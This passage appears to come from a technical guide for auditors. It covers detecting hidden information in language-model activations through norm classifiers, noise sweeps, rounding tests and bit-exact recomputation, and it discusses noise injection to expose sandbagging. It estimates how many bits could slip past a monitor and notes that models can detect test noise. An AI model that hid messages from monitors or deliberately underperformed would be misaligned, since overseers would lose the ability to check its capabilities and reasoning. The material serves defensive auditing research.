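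The pattern differed in TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. Small changes in norm raised its loss about five times as much as changes in direction. But this may not hold for every model with RMSNorm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They turned activations at one layer towards a chosen concept and multiplied the norms by 0.9 to 1.2. When the turn was slight, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 1.10 to 1.12 times its usual level at every norm tested.

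Norms mattered much more after a strong turn. Increasing them by 20 per cent reduced perplexity from 152 to 84 times its usual level, but changed how well the model expressed the concept by less than 1.5 percentage points. In those experiments, the norm affected the text's fluency far more than its content.

### Training a classifier on norms alone

A second test is to train one classifier to predict a property from complete activations, another from activations rescaled to length one, and a third from norms alone. If the norm contains information about the property, the classifier trained on norms should do better than guessing. If the norm contains information that the direction lacks, the classifier trained on complete activations should also do better than the one trained on rescaled activations.

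Aparin and Gaintseva ran this comparison for truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of texts with positive or negative sentiment. Classifiers trained on norms alone were right 45 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Rescaling the activations never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-70B on film reviews, accuracy was 91.2 per cent with complete activations, 91.0 per cent with rescaled ones and 52.4 per cent with norms alone.

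Truthfulness was a possible exception, since norms did slightly better than 50 per cent in all seven models. But a difference in length between true and false answers could produce a margin that small.

Token position is the main source of false alarms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activation norm at the last token of a prompt had a standard deviation of 8 per cent of its average. Pooling all the tokens in each prompt raised this to 140 per cent, largely because the first token has a much larger norm than the others. A classifier trained on activations from different positions could appear to detect a property when it was only detecting position.

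Token identity can mislead in the same way. Vardhan and Teja used norms alone to predict a word's part of speech and were right 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. But "the" is nearly always an article and "of" nearly always a preposition, so norms that differ from word to word could produce this result. They also found that words deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure tended to have larger norms. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation, and part of that correlation might come from the words' positions.

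The simplest control is to compare only activations for the same token at the same position, such as a question mark that is always the fiftieth token. If there aren't enough such examples, the auditor can train a classifier on token and position, then check whether adding the norm improves its predictions on new texts.

A result near 50 per cent can also mislead, because the norm may still carry a signal. Suppose the norm in the running example naturally varies by 8 per cent around 64, and the model raises it by 1 per cent for "yes" and lowers it by 1 per cent for "no". A classifier would be right only about 55 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need about a thousand test examples to distinguish this reliably from guessing. A later layer could read the same signal much more accurately if it could predict the usual norm from the context. The auditor can do the same by predicting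 each norm from the token, the position and the direction, then testing the difference between the actual and predicted norms.

The type of classifier also matters, because a linear classifier applied to one number can only set one cut-off. It would miss a code in which a medium norm means "yes" and both high and low norms mean "no". A classifier with several cut-offs would detect this code.

### Fitting scale-based interventions

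Neither of these tests would reliably detect an onion code, which survives division by the norm. To look for one, an auditor can repeat the experiment of Csordás and colleagues. The auditor guesses which items the model stores and in what order, learns a vector for each item and a scale for each place in the order, and then replaces one item with another. If the output changes only as intended, the fitted code describes something the model uses.

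Two comparisons are essential. The first repeats the intervention with a scale that doesn't depend on position, to check that the scales matter. The second gives each position its own directions, because the scale-based method can also succeed on networks that use directions. At size 1,024, the scale-based method worked 98 per cent of the time on the networks that hadn't received their own outputs, although directions alone explained their behaviour perfectly. The researchers suggest that the fitted scales can imitate gates that close one after another. Success with scales is therefore good evidence for a magnitude code only where the direction-based version fails.

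Failure is harder to interpret because the auditor may have guessed the wrong items or the wrong relation between position and scale. The method also needs a known target output, such as a sequence the model should repeat, and a model with a hidden message may not provide one.

### How likely magnitude codes are in large models

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent features as directions. Its strong version covers every feature a network uses, and its weak version covers only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list supporting evidence for many features, including sentiment, truthfulness and geographic location. But they point out that evidence about one feature doesn't establish how a model represents another, and that results from one model may not apply to another model.

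*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false", but most of the known exceptions don't store information in magnitude. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them. Dividing by the norm preserves the circle because each day keeps its angle. Of the counterexamples in the survey, only the recurrent networks clearly use magnitude.

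A feature can also seem non-linear because the researcher has defined it badly. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the experimenters instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent. A failed linear probe is therefore not enough reason to suspect that the model stores the feature in magnitude.

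Large transformers probably store information mainly in the directions of their activations rather than the magnitudes, because directions survive normalisation. Two random directions overlap by about 0.125 in 64 dimensions but only by about 0.016 in 4,096, so a large model can use far more directions before they interfere badly. A transformer also keeps separate activations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to compress a whole sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models might still favour compressed codes, because they represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, but they didn't test this.

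Most measurements in large models suggest that direction carries more information than magnitude. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that their norms stayed in a narrow band and that direction, not magnitude, drove their behaviour. However, Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms at the last token of a prompt varied by 6 to 9 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models but by 53 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Even in Gemma, they couldn't identify the concepts they tested from norms alone.

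A narrow range of norms also limits how much information they can carry. If norms vary by 8 per cent and a reader can measure them to within 1 per cent, Shannon's formula gives about 3 bits per activation, even if all the variation encodes a message. That is about half the earlier estimate for norms between 64 and 128.

*Massive activations* are single numbers in the residual stream that can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, usually at the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the activations containing them keep nearly the same norm and direction across different inputs and through the middle layers. They therefore can't carry much information about the input, despite their size. McClendon and colleagues found that the positions of the largest numbers within the activation differ between training runs of the same model but stay the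 same across unrelated texts.

Massive activations can still interfere with an auditor's tests. If one number in the running example is 1,000 and the rest are about 1, the norm is about 1,002. Doubling all the other numbers would raise the norm by only 0.6 per cent, so a test based on it would barely register the change. The auditor should measure the norm again, leaving out the few largest numbers.

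This evidence comes mostly from ordinary transformers and covers concepts that researchers chose in advance, in models not trained to evade a monitor. The case for fitting scale-based interventions is stronger for models that must carry information forward in a fixed-size vector. These include *state-space models*, which, like recurrent networks, compress the preceding text into a single state, and perhaps latent reasoning models, which pass their own activations from one step to the next.

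## Adding noise as a test and as a defence

Adding random noise to an activation obscures its smallest components first. An auditor can add noise to test whether the model's behaviour depends on those components, or leave it on permanently as a defence to block faint signals. Both uses depend on how much noise the rest of the model can tolerate.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from near the start of GPT-2 Small and rotated them towards random directions, keeping the norm fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This range of rotations with little effect is called an *activation plateau*, and it did not appear when they started from random vectors instead of real activations. The faint signal in the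 running example rotates the activation by about 0.6 degrees, so it would lie far inside a plateau of that width.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They gradually blended one prompt's activations after the first layer into the other's. The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped partway along, and then stayed close to that of the second. The researchers call the areas where the output barely changes *stable regions*. Two prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", produced a steady change with no jump, perhaps because both lay in the same region.

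Models with random weights had no stable regions. The boundaries appeared during training and were sharper in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in several model families but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. A transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the output of the MLP blocks fixed, but doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference.

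### Meaningful and random directions

One theory is that plateaus are a form of error correction. Features in superposition interfere slightly with one another, so the network would need to suppress this interference while still responding to real features. If so, it should be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction by rotating activations at layer 2:

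new activation = cos(α) × a + sin(α) × ‖a‖ × d

where a is the original activation, ‖a‖ is its norm, d is a direction at a right angle to it and α is the angle of rotation. They measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved as a result, and took the median over 30 short pieces of text. For each direction they recorded the angle at which this response crossed a threshold, which marked the end of the plateau.

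To get meaningful directions, they subtracted the average activations for matched sets of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". This gave 33 directions for concepts, human languages and programming languages. They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions, using 318 pairs that hardly overlapped, and fitted the results to

x^p + y^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture when the plateau ends, each as a share of the amount needed when that direction is used alone. If a model responds only to the overall size of a change, p is 2. An even mixture then ends the plateau when x and y are both 0.71, which is the same total size as for one direction alone. A higher p means that the mixture has to go further. The exponent compares mixtures with single directions, and doesn't describe how quickly the response grows with the angle.

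| Type of direction, in Gemma-2-9B | Median exponent | Mean exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 | 2.03 |

The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. As the researchers turned the meaningful directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

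The pattern is consistent, but the difference is small. With p at 2.3, an even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5 per cent larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. If the same formula held for mixtures of 100 features, which the study didn't test, the figure would be about 35 per cent. The true difference may be larger, because the directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, and using moderately misaligned directions lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6.

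The researchers acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than error correction. They also searched for directions with high exponents, and their preliminary results included directions that didn't behave like features. An auditor therefore can't find hidden features by looking for high exponents alone.

### Signals that fade over later layers

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and followed them through the network. Over later layers, the altered activation turned back towards its original direction, and its component along the added vector shrank roughly exponentially. Because the component itself shrank, later layers must have been partly cancelling it. Some of the fading could also be dilution, since norms usually grow from layer to layer and a signal of fixed size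 then makes up a smaller share of the activation.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found related behaviour with artificial activations. They inserted random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. The norms of real activations usually grew moderately at each layer. The norms of the artificial ones often shrank at first, but after more layers they grew at close to the normal rate. This suggests that the models had moved the artificial activations towards regions where real ones occur.

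The initial difference was large enough to use for detection. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple threshold on norm growth scored between 0.965 and 0.997 at the best layer, depending on the model. An auditor could use this to look for replaced activations, but the experiment didn't test the much harder case of a faint signal added to a real activation.

### Why a trained reader could still use a faint signal

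These findings suggest that models ignore many faint changes to their activations, so an auditor who finds a component at 1 per cent of the norm shouldn't assume that it affects anything. But the experiments mostly used random directions or familiar concepts, so the findings may not hold for a reader trained to respond to one specific pattern.

In 4,096 dimensions, a random change with a norm of 0.64 typically has a component of only about 0.01 along any one direction. The faint signal in the running example has the same norm but lies entirely along the direction its reader uses, so the reader receives about 64 times as much. A model could therefore show no response to any of thousands of random changes of this size and still respond to the signal.

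Training also determines where the boundaries between stable regions lie. If a model were rewarded for using a faint signal, training could place a boundary so that the signal pushes the activation across it. In CycleGAN, the network trained to read such a signal became so sensitive that noise of about 0.01 ruined its reconstructions.

A model can still have the information after a signal fades. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama, without training it for the task, which of ten sentences contained the added vector. When they injected the vector at early layers, Llama was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83 per cent of the time.

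Attention is a likely explanation. When the researchers injected the vector at layer 2 in a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the correct sentence. Attention could therefore copy information about the injection to other tokens before the original signal faded. The researchers describe these injections as highly salient, so the result doesn't show that a much fainter signal would survive. Even so, an auditor should check other token positions before concluding that a signal has gone.

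### Running a noise sweep

An auditor can use a noise sweep to test whether a model depends on faint information, even without knowing what that information is. The auditor adds fresh Gaussian noise to every number in a chosen layer's activations, runs the rest of the model, and repeats this at increasing noise levels. This gives one curve for the change in the model's output and a separate accuracy curve for each of many abilities. An ability that fails at a much lower noise level than the others may depend on faint information.

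How early it fails depends on the code. The table compares two codes in the running example. The even-and-odd scheme stores one bit in each of the 4,096 numbers, while the fixed yes-or-no pattern of 0.01 shifts stores one bit in the whole activation. The figures assume that a reader can separate the pattern from the rest of the activation.

| Noise added to each number (standard deviation) | Turn in the activation | Errors in the even-and-odd code | Errors in the single bit |
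|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.2° | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 1.7° | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 17° | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 45° | 50% | 26% |

The even-and-odd code is useless by the time the noise has turned the activation by 2 degrees. If the rest of the model were still on a plateau at that point, the loss of any ability that relied on this code would stand out. The single bit survives much more noise, because the reader combines evidence from all 4,096 numbers and most of the noise cancels. It starts to fail at about the point where an ordinary model may be failing too. A sweep is therefore a good test for dense codes but a poor one for short messages spread across the whole activation.

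Difficult tasks are the most likely source of false alarms. A model that can barely do long multiplication may lose that ability under noise before it stops recognising French, even if multiplication doesn't depend on faint signals. Comparing abilities of similar difficulty helps, as does running the same noise sweep on an earlier version of the model. If one ability has become much more fragile since that version but is just as accurate without noise, the auditor has a better reason to investigate.

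The right amount of noise also depends on the model. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise throughout eight models while they processed a sentence. The highest noise level at which a model still answered simple questions with at least 95 per cent accuracy ranged from 0.004 to 0.27 across models. An auditor should set the noise relative to the typical size of the numbers at each layer, leaving out the massive activations. If one number were 1,000 and the rest about 1, noise at 10 per cent of the norm would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and swamp nearly all the others.

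Running the noise sweep at several layers can help locate where the model reads the hidden information. If noise at layer 10 ruins an ability but noise at layer 20 doesn't, the model has probably read the information between those layers. The noise at layer 20 should be at least as large relative to the activation, because otherwise the difference might only reflect growth in the activation's norm.

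The model may also be able to detect the test. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences with noise and asked models which one it was. All eight models could reach about 80 per cent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 per cent, at noise levels that barely affected their answers to simple questions.

Asking a model directly whether someone has disturbed it is less reliable. Hahami and colleagues found that the added vectors made Llama more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this explained all of its apparent success. Fornasiere and colleagues checked for the same problem and found it didn't explain their results. Most of their models reported strong noise at least 95.9 per cent of the time. When there was no noise, no model reported it more than 12.6 per cent of the time.

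A model that tries to behave well only during tests could use noise as a clue that it is being tested, though the study doesn't show that a model would behave differently because it had detected noise. Leaving the same noise on in ordinary use would remove that clue, but it could also make the model perform worse.

### Exposing deliberately hidden abilities

Adding noise can also reveal an ability that a model is hiding. A model that deliberately does badly on a test is *sandbagging*, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that it can't do something dangerous. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding increasing amounts of noise to a model's weights and measuring how its test score changes. According to the 2025 conference version, ordinary models get predictably worse, while sandbagging models behave anomalously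 and can even improve.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) attributes this to the noise disrupting whatever makes the model underperform while leaving its core abilities partly intact. The auditor is therefore looking for an ability that appears when something else fails, rather than one that fails early, as in the sweep for faint signals. An improvement is the more striking result, since noise should rarely help a model that isn't sandbagging. It shows only that the noise broke the mechanism behind the sandbagging before it broke the ability, not that the mechanism was faint.

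Weight noise also differs from activation noise in that, once added, it stays the same for every token, so each random draw produces a slightly different model. The outcome can depend heavily on the draw. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school maths problems. When a prompt told the model to sandbag, noise restored its performance for some random seeds but not others. An auditor should therefore try many draws and shouldn't treat a few failures as evidence that a model has no hidden capabilities.

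On a multiple-choice test, a higher score after adding noise is evidence of a hidden ability only if it is clearly above the score expected from guessing. A model that deliberately chooses wrong answers can score below 25 per cent on questions with four options, and enough noise could raise its score to 25 per cent by making it guess at random. Maths questions that require a written number largely avoid this problem, because a random answer is almost never correct.

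A more careful sandbagger could copy the way a weaker model fails. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models, some of them to underperform, and another team try to identify the underperformers. Methods based only on the models' accuracy failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well. This result shows that a plausible score without noise is little reassurance, but it isn't direct evidence against noise injection, which alters the weights.

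### How much information noise leaves

As a defence, noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio in Shannon's formula. Suppose that the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times that of the signal. Its power is then 100 times the signal's, so S/N is 0.01:

½ log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.0072 bits per number

4,096 × 0.0072 ≈ 29 bits

Together, the 4,096 numbers can still carry about 29 bits, though each carries almost nothing alone. That is far below the 8,900 bits that fit when rounding was the only noise, but it is enough to pick out one of about 500 million possible messages. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, with fresh noise at each token, the total would be about 29,000 bits.

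For signals this weak, doubling the noise cuts the capacity to about a quarter. Reducing the capacity below one bit per activation takes noise of about 0.54 per number, more than half as large as the activation's own values. Few models are likely to work well with that much noise. *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that noise heavily changed the model's output while only partly weakening a signal planted in the residual stream.

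The noise has to enter between the writer and the reader. If it enters before the writer, the writer reads it as part of the activation, and by Costa's result, interference known to the writer doesn't reduce the capacity at all. An auditor who doesn't know where the writer and reader are may have to add noise at many layers. The noise should also be fresh for every token, because a reader could learn to subtract a fixed pattern.

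Noise works much better when combined with a monitor. In the earlier estimates, a monitor that could predict 99 per cent of the variation in an activation could still miss about 6,700 bits of hidden information. The strongest signal it could miss had a standard deviation of 0.0067. Adding noise of 0.1 per number after the monitor has recorded the activation reduces that signal's S/N for the intended reader to only about 0.0045, and the hidden capacity to about 13 bits. The noise has to come after the recording because earlier noise would also obscure the signal from the monitor.

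### Noise during training

Noise added only at run time doesn't change the model's weights, so the writer can't strengthen its signal and the reader can't learn to average out the noise. An existing code may therefore fail at noise levels far below those at which Shannon's limit would rule out sending the same amount of information. With noise during training, the writer and reader can both adapt to it.

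A network can adapt to the noise by writing a stronger signal. In the running example, the signal would need a standard deviation of about 0.44 to carry 8,900 bits through noise of 0.1. That signal would account for about a sixth of the activation's total power, and many monitors that miss a 0.01 signal would have a good chance of detecting it. The network can also adapt by carrying less information, and training may drop the information altogether if it isn't worth the extra strength.

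An experiment with communicating agents shows the first response. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained small networks to solve problems together by exchanging messages. In use, each message had to be a single bit. During training, the sender could output any number m, and the receiver got

logistic(m + noise)

where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a noise level of 2, a message of +1 falls below zero about 31 per cent of the time, and the receiver may mistake it for its opposite. A message of +6 does so only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The agents learned to send values near two extremes, so converting the messages to single bits lost very little. Without noise, they could have relied on small differences between intermediate values, which the conversion would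 have destroyed.

A *variational autoencoder* shows the second response. This kind of network compresses its input into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the input from a noisy copy of the list. For each number, the encoder chooses a mean μ and a noise level σ. The training loss includes a penalty for each one:

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero only when μ is 0 and σ is 1, which makes the number pure noise. Making the number informative raises the penalty, so training does this only if the reconstruction improves enough to outweigh the increase.

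The simplest version, in which every step is linear, has an exact threshold. Let λ be the variance of one independent component of the input and v the error variance that the decoder assumes. If λ is less than v, the best encoder stores nothing about the component. Above the threshold it stores ½ log₂(λ/v) bits, so a component with four times the threshold variance gets one bit. This amount rises smoothly from zero, so components just above the threshold are stored weakly, and "strongly or not at all" is only a tendency.

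Transformers don't have this explicit penalty, but normalisation imposes a looser one, because a stronger signal leaves a smaller share of the activation for everything else. The general pattern is consistent with Bashkirova and colleagues' results with CycleGAN, where training with noise reduced hidden signals but didn't eliminate them. Such training can also remove faint information that the model uses legitimately.

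Ordinary language-model training may apply little of this pressure. The usual form of training noise is *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero. Fornasiere and colleagues note that many recent language models omit it, although some large ones still use it. An auditor should ask whether a model was trained with noise and, if so, at which layers and at what strength.

Even then, a short message could remain faint. In the running example, at a noise level of 0.1, a reader that can separate the pattern from the rest of the activation would misread the single yes-or-no bit less than once in a billion times. Training with that much noise would therefore do little to make the model write the bit more strongly.

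## Reducing numerical precision as a test and as a defence

Coarser arithmetic obscures the smallest components of an activation much as added noise does, and developers already use it because it makes models cheaper to run. Unlike random noise, however, ordinary rounding always gives the same result for a given number. A network can therefore use rounding as a step in a calculation, and a layer with access to an activation may be able to predict its rounding errors.

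### Computing with underflow

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an image classifier built entirely from linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one, so most networks put a non-linear step between layers. This network relied on the rounding of numbers near zero instead.

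In the 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Call it m. The format also has special values between zero and m, but some software turns them off, and any result smaller than m then becomes zero. Engineers call this *underflow*. It breaks the rule that (a + b) × c equals a × c + b × c. In OpenAI's example, a is 0.4m, b is 0.5m and c is 1/m:

(a + b) × c = 0 × (1/m) = 0

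a × c + b × c = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9

The example ignores how the computer would store a and b, which are both smaller than m. But the computer can store a = 2.5m and b = −1.6m, and these values also give 0 one way and 0.9 the other.

The network divided its first layer's outputs by 2¹²⁵, which made underflow act as a threshold. Any output with an absolute value below 0.5 then fell below m and became zero, while larger ones stayed nonzero.

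OpenAI first trained a linear network with *backpropagation*, the usual method, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The network classified 92 per cent of unseen handwritten digits correctly. The researchers then used *evolution strategies*, which try many random changes to the weights, score each altered network by running it, and move the weights towards the changes that scored best. With activations small enough to underflow, accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent. A better training method alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because truly linear classifiers don't do much better than 92 per cent on this task.

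In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a similar principle. The model used 8-bit integers and had no explicit non-linear steps between layers. It relied instead on clipping, which replaces any result outside the format's range with the nearest value inside it. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation. But training it required over a million altered copies of the model per update and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

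### Why gradients miss rounding

A graph of rounding looks like a staircase. Its slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, so learning would stop if training software used this slope. The software therefore usually computes gradients as if rounding left the number unchanged, and these gradients contain no information about where the jumps are.

Suppose one number in an activation is 1.237. Rounding it to bf16 gives 158/128, whose last fraction bit is 0. Raising the number by 0.002 changes the stored value to 159/128, whose last bit is 1. A layer that used this bit would get the opposite message, but the gradient would reflect only the effect of a 0.002 change. Backpropagation therefore cannot directly train one layer to set the bit and another to use it.

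This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces codes in individual low-order bits, but not to doubt that it produces faint signals in general. The 0.01 shifts in the running example affect later layers smoothly, so gradients can strengthen or weaken them. Networks like those of Özyılkan and colleagues could even learn the even-and-odd scheme by backpropagation, because its levels are more than two bf16 steps apart.

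The argument also depends on the training method. Evolution strategies score the network as it runs, rounding errors included, so training can exploit those errors. Sarkar and colleagues used the method to fine-tune a language model with 14 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small networks. Reinforcement learning also scores real outputs, but the usual versions update the weights by backpropagation. An auditor should ask whether any stage of training chose weights only by running the model and scoring the result.

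### Why low-order bits vary between runs

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a rounding step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again, so the two totals differ by one low-order bit.

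Each number that a layer outputs is a sum of many products, often thousands. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models split such sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that results vary mainly because of changes in the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. A different batch size can make the software split the sums differently, and a user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The common explanation is that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, but the researchers got identical bits every time when they repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU.

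*LLM-42* (2026) notes that this affects attention and normalisation as well as matrix multiplication, and that small differences pass from layer to layer and sometimes change a token. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

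The exact result of a calculation also depends on the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that successive generations of NVIDIA's matrix units handle intermediate digits differently. They ran seven test multiplications with an existing 32-bit method on three types of GPU, and none gave identical bits on all three.

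Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect by running models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these set-ups, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Recomputing activations

This variation makes a code in the last bits unreliable. Memory returns exactly the bits that a layer stored, but the writer first has to calculate which bits to store. If a change in batch size moves its result by one rounding step, it may store the wrong ones. Spreading each message over many numbers or using larger shifts would make the code more robust, but larger shifts are easier for a monitor to detect.

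An auditor can't count on the variation lasting, because developers have good reasons to remove it. Thinking Machines rewrote the main operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. They also found that reinforcement learning could fail when the model's numbers were rounded differently in training than in use, unless the training corrected for the mismatch. Their version took 42 seconds on a test that the standard software finished in 26. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, has since described operations whose results don't depend on the batch, with minimal loss of speed.

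Exact reproducibility would preserve a code hidden in an activation's last bits, but it also lets an auditor recompute the activation and compare every bit. Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that such exact recomputation is often possible even with standard software. The auditor needs a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, except for some integer-quantised models whose software added partial sums in an unpredictable order.

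The auditor doesn't need the same hardware, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of a small Qwen model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers that Cankaya checked. The operator can save a short cryptographic fingerprint of one late activation instead of saving every activation, and this is enough to check the calculations that led to it. If an operator falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records, checking 3,200 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

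A perfect match would show that nobody had altered the calculation from outside, for example by inserting a message into the low-order bits. It wouldn't rule out a code that the model itself produces, because recomputing the activation would reproduce that code too. Exact reproducibility also lets an auditor test the effect of a single low-order bit. If flipping the bit changes the model's answer, the flip must have caused the change, because nothing else differed between the runs.

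When exact matching isn't possible, the auditor has to allow for innocent differences, and these can be larger than a hidden signal. Cankaya found that activations differed by 1 to 5 per cent of their norm between two major versions of NVIDIA's software, while the signal in the running example is only 1 per cent.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles such differences statistically. It first measures how much results vary among acceptable set-ups, then flags anything outside that range. Using compressed copies of activations, the method could detect secret 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two output tokens. But quantisation disturbs the whole activation, and a faint signal that stayed within the normal range would pass the test.

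### Running a rounding test

An auditor can test for a code in low-order bits by setting the last few fraction bits to zero at a chosen layer, running the rest of the model, and measuring its abilities. As a control, the auditor adds random noise of the same size to the original activation and stores the result in the usual format. The control is needed because any change of that size might reduce performance, even if the bits held no code.

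Suppose a model stores one bit of a message in the sixth fraction bit of each bf16 number, and the seventh (the last) is effectively random. The table shows how often a reader would get a message bit wrong for numbers between 1 and 2.

| Fraction bits removed | Errors after setting them to zero | Errors after adding noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 0% | 16% |
| Last two | 50% | 40% |
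| Last three | 50% | 50% |

A message hidden in the sixth bit survives the removal of the seventh, but noise of the same size sometimes corrupts it by changing the sixth bit. Removing the sixth bit destroys the message completely, while noise of that size leaves a trace of it. Even if 40 per cent of the bits are read wrongly, 4,096 numbers could together carry about 110 bits.

A signal that is merely faint, such as the fixed yes-or-no pattern of 0.01 shifts, doesn't depend on any particular bit, so removing bits should damage it about as much as adding noise of equal size. The best evidence for a code in the low-order bits would therefore be an ability that is unaffected until one particular bit is removed and then fails at once, but weakens gradually as noise is added.

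A gap without such a sudden failure is harder to interpret. Rounding can do more harm than noise even when there is no code, because it makes the same error every time the same activation occurs, while fresh noise partly averages out. Setting bits to zero also makes the numbers slightly smaller on average, which lowers the norm, so the auditor should add the average loss back.

A useful extra control is to record the rounding errors, shuffle them among numbers with the same exponent, and add them to the original activation. This keeps the errors the same size but breaks their connection with the bits that rounding removed.

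The auditor also has to remove the bits in the right place, because rounding only the copy that one layer reads leaves the full value in the residual stream, where other layers can read it. As with a noise sweep, repeating the test at several layers can help locate where the network reads the hidden bits. Small effects are much easier to measure when runs are exactly reproducible.

### How much information fits in FP8

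For numbers between 1 and 2, the E4M3 version of FP8 has steps of 1/8, sixteen times as wide as those of bf16. The rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.125 / √12, or about 0.036. Shannon's formula then gives

S/N = (0.01 / 0.036)² ≈ 0.077

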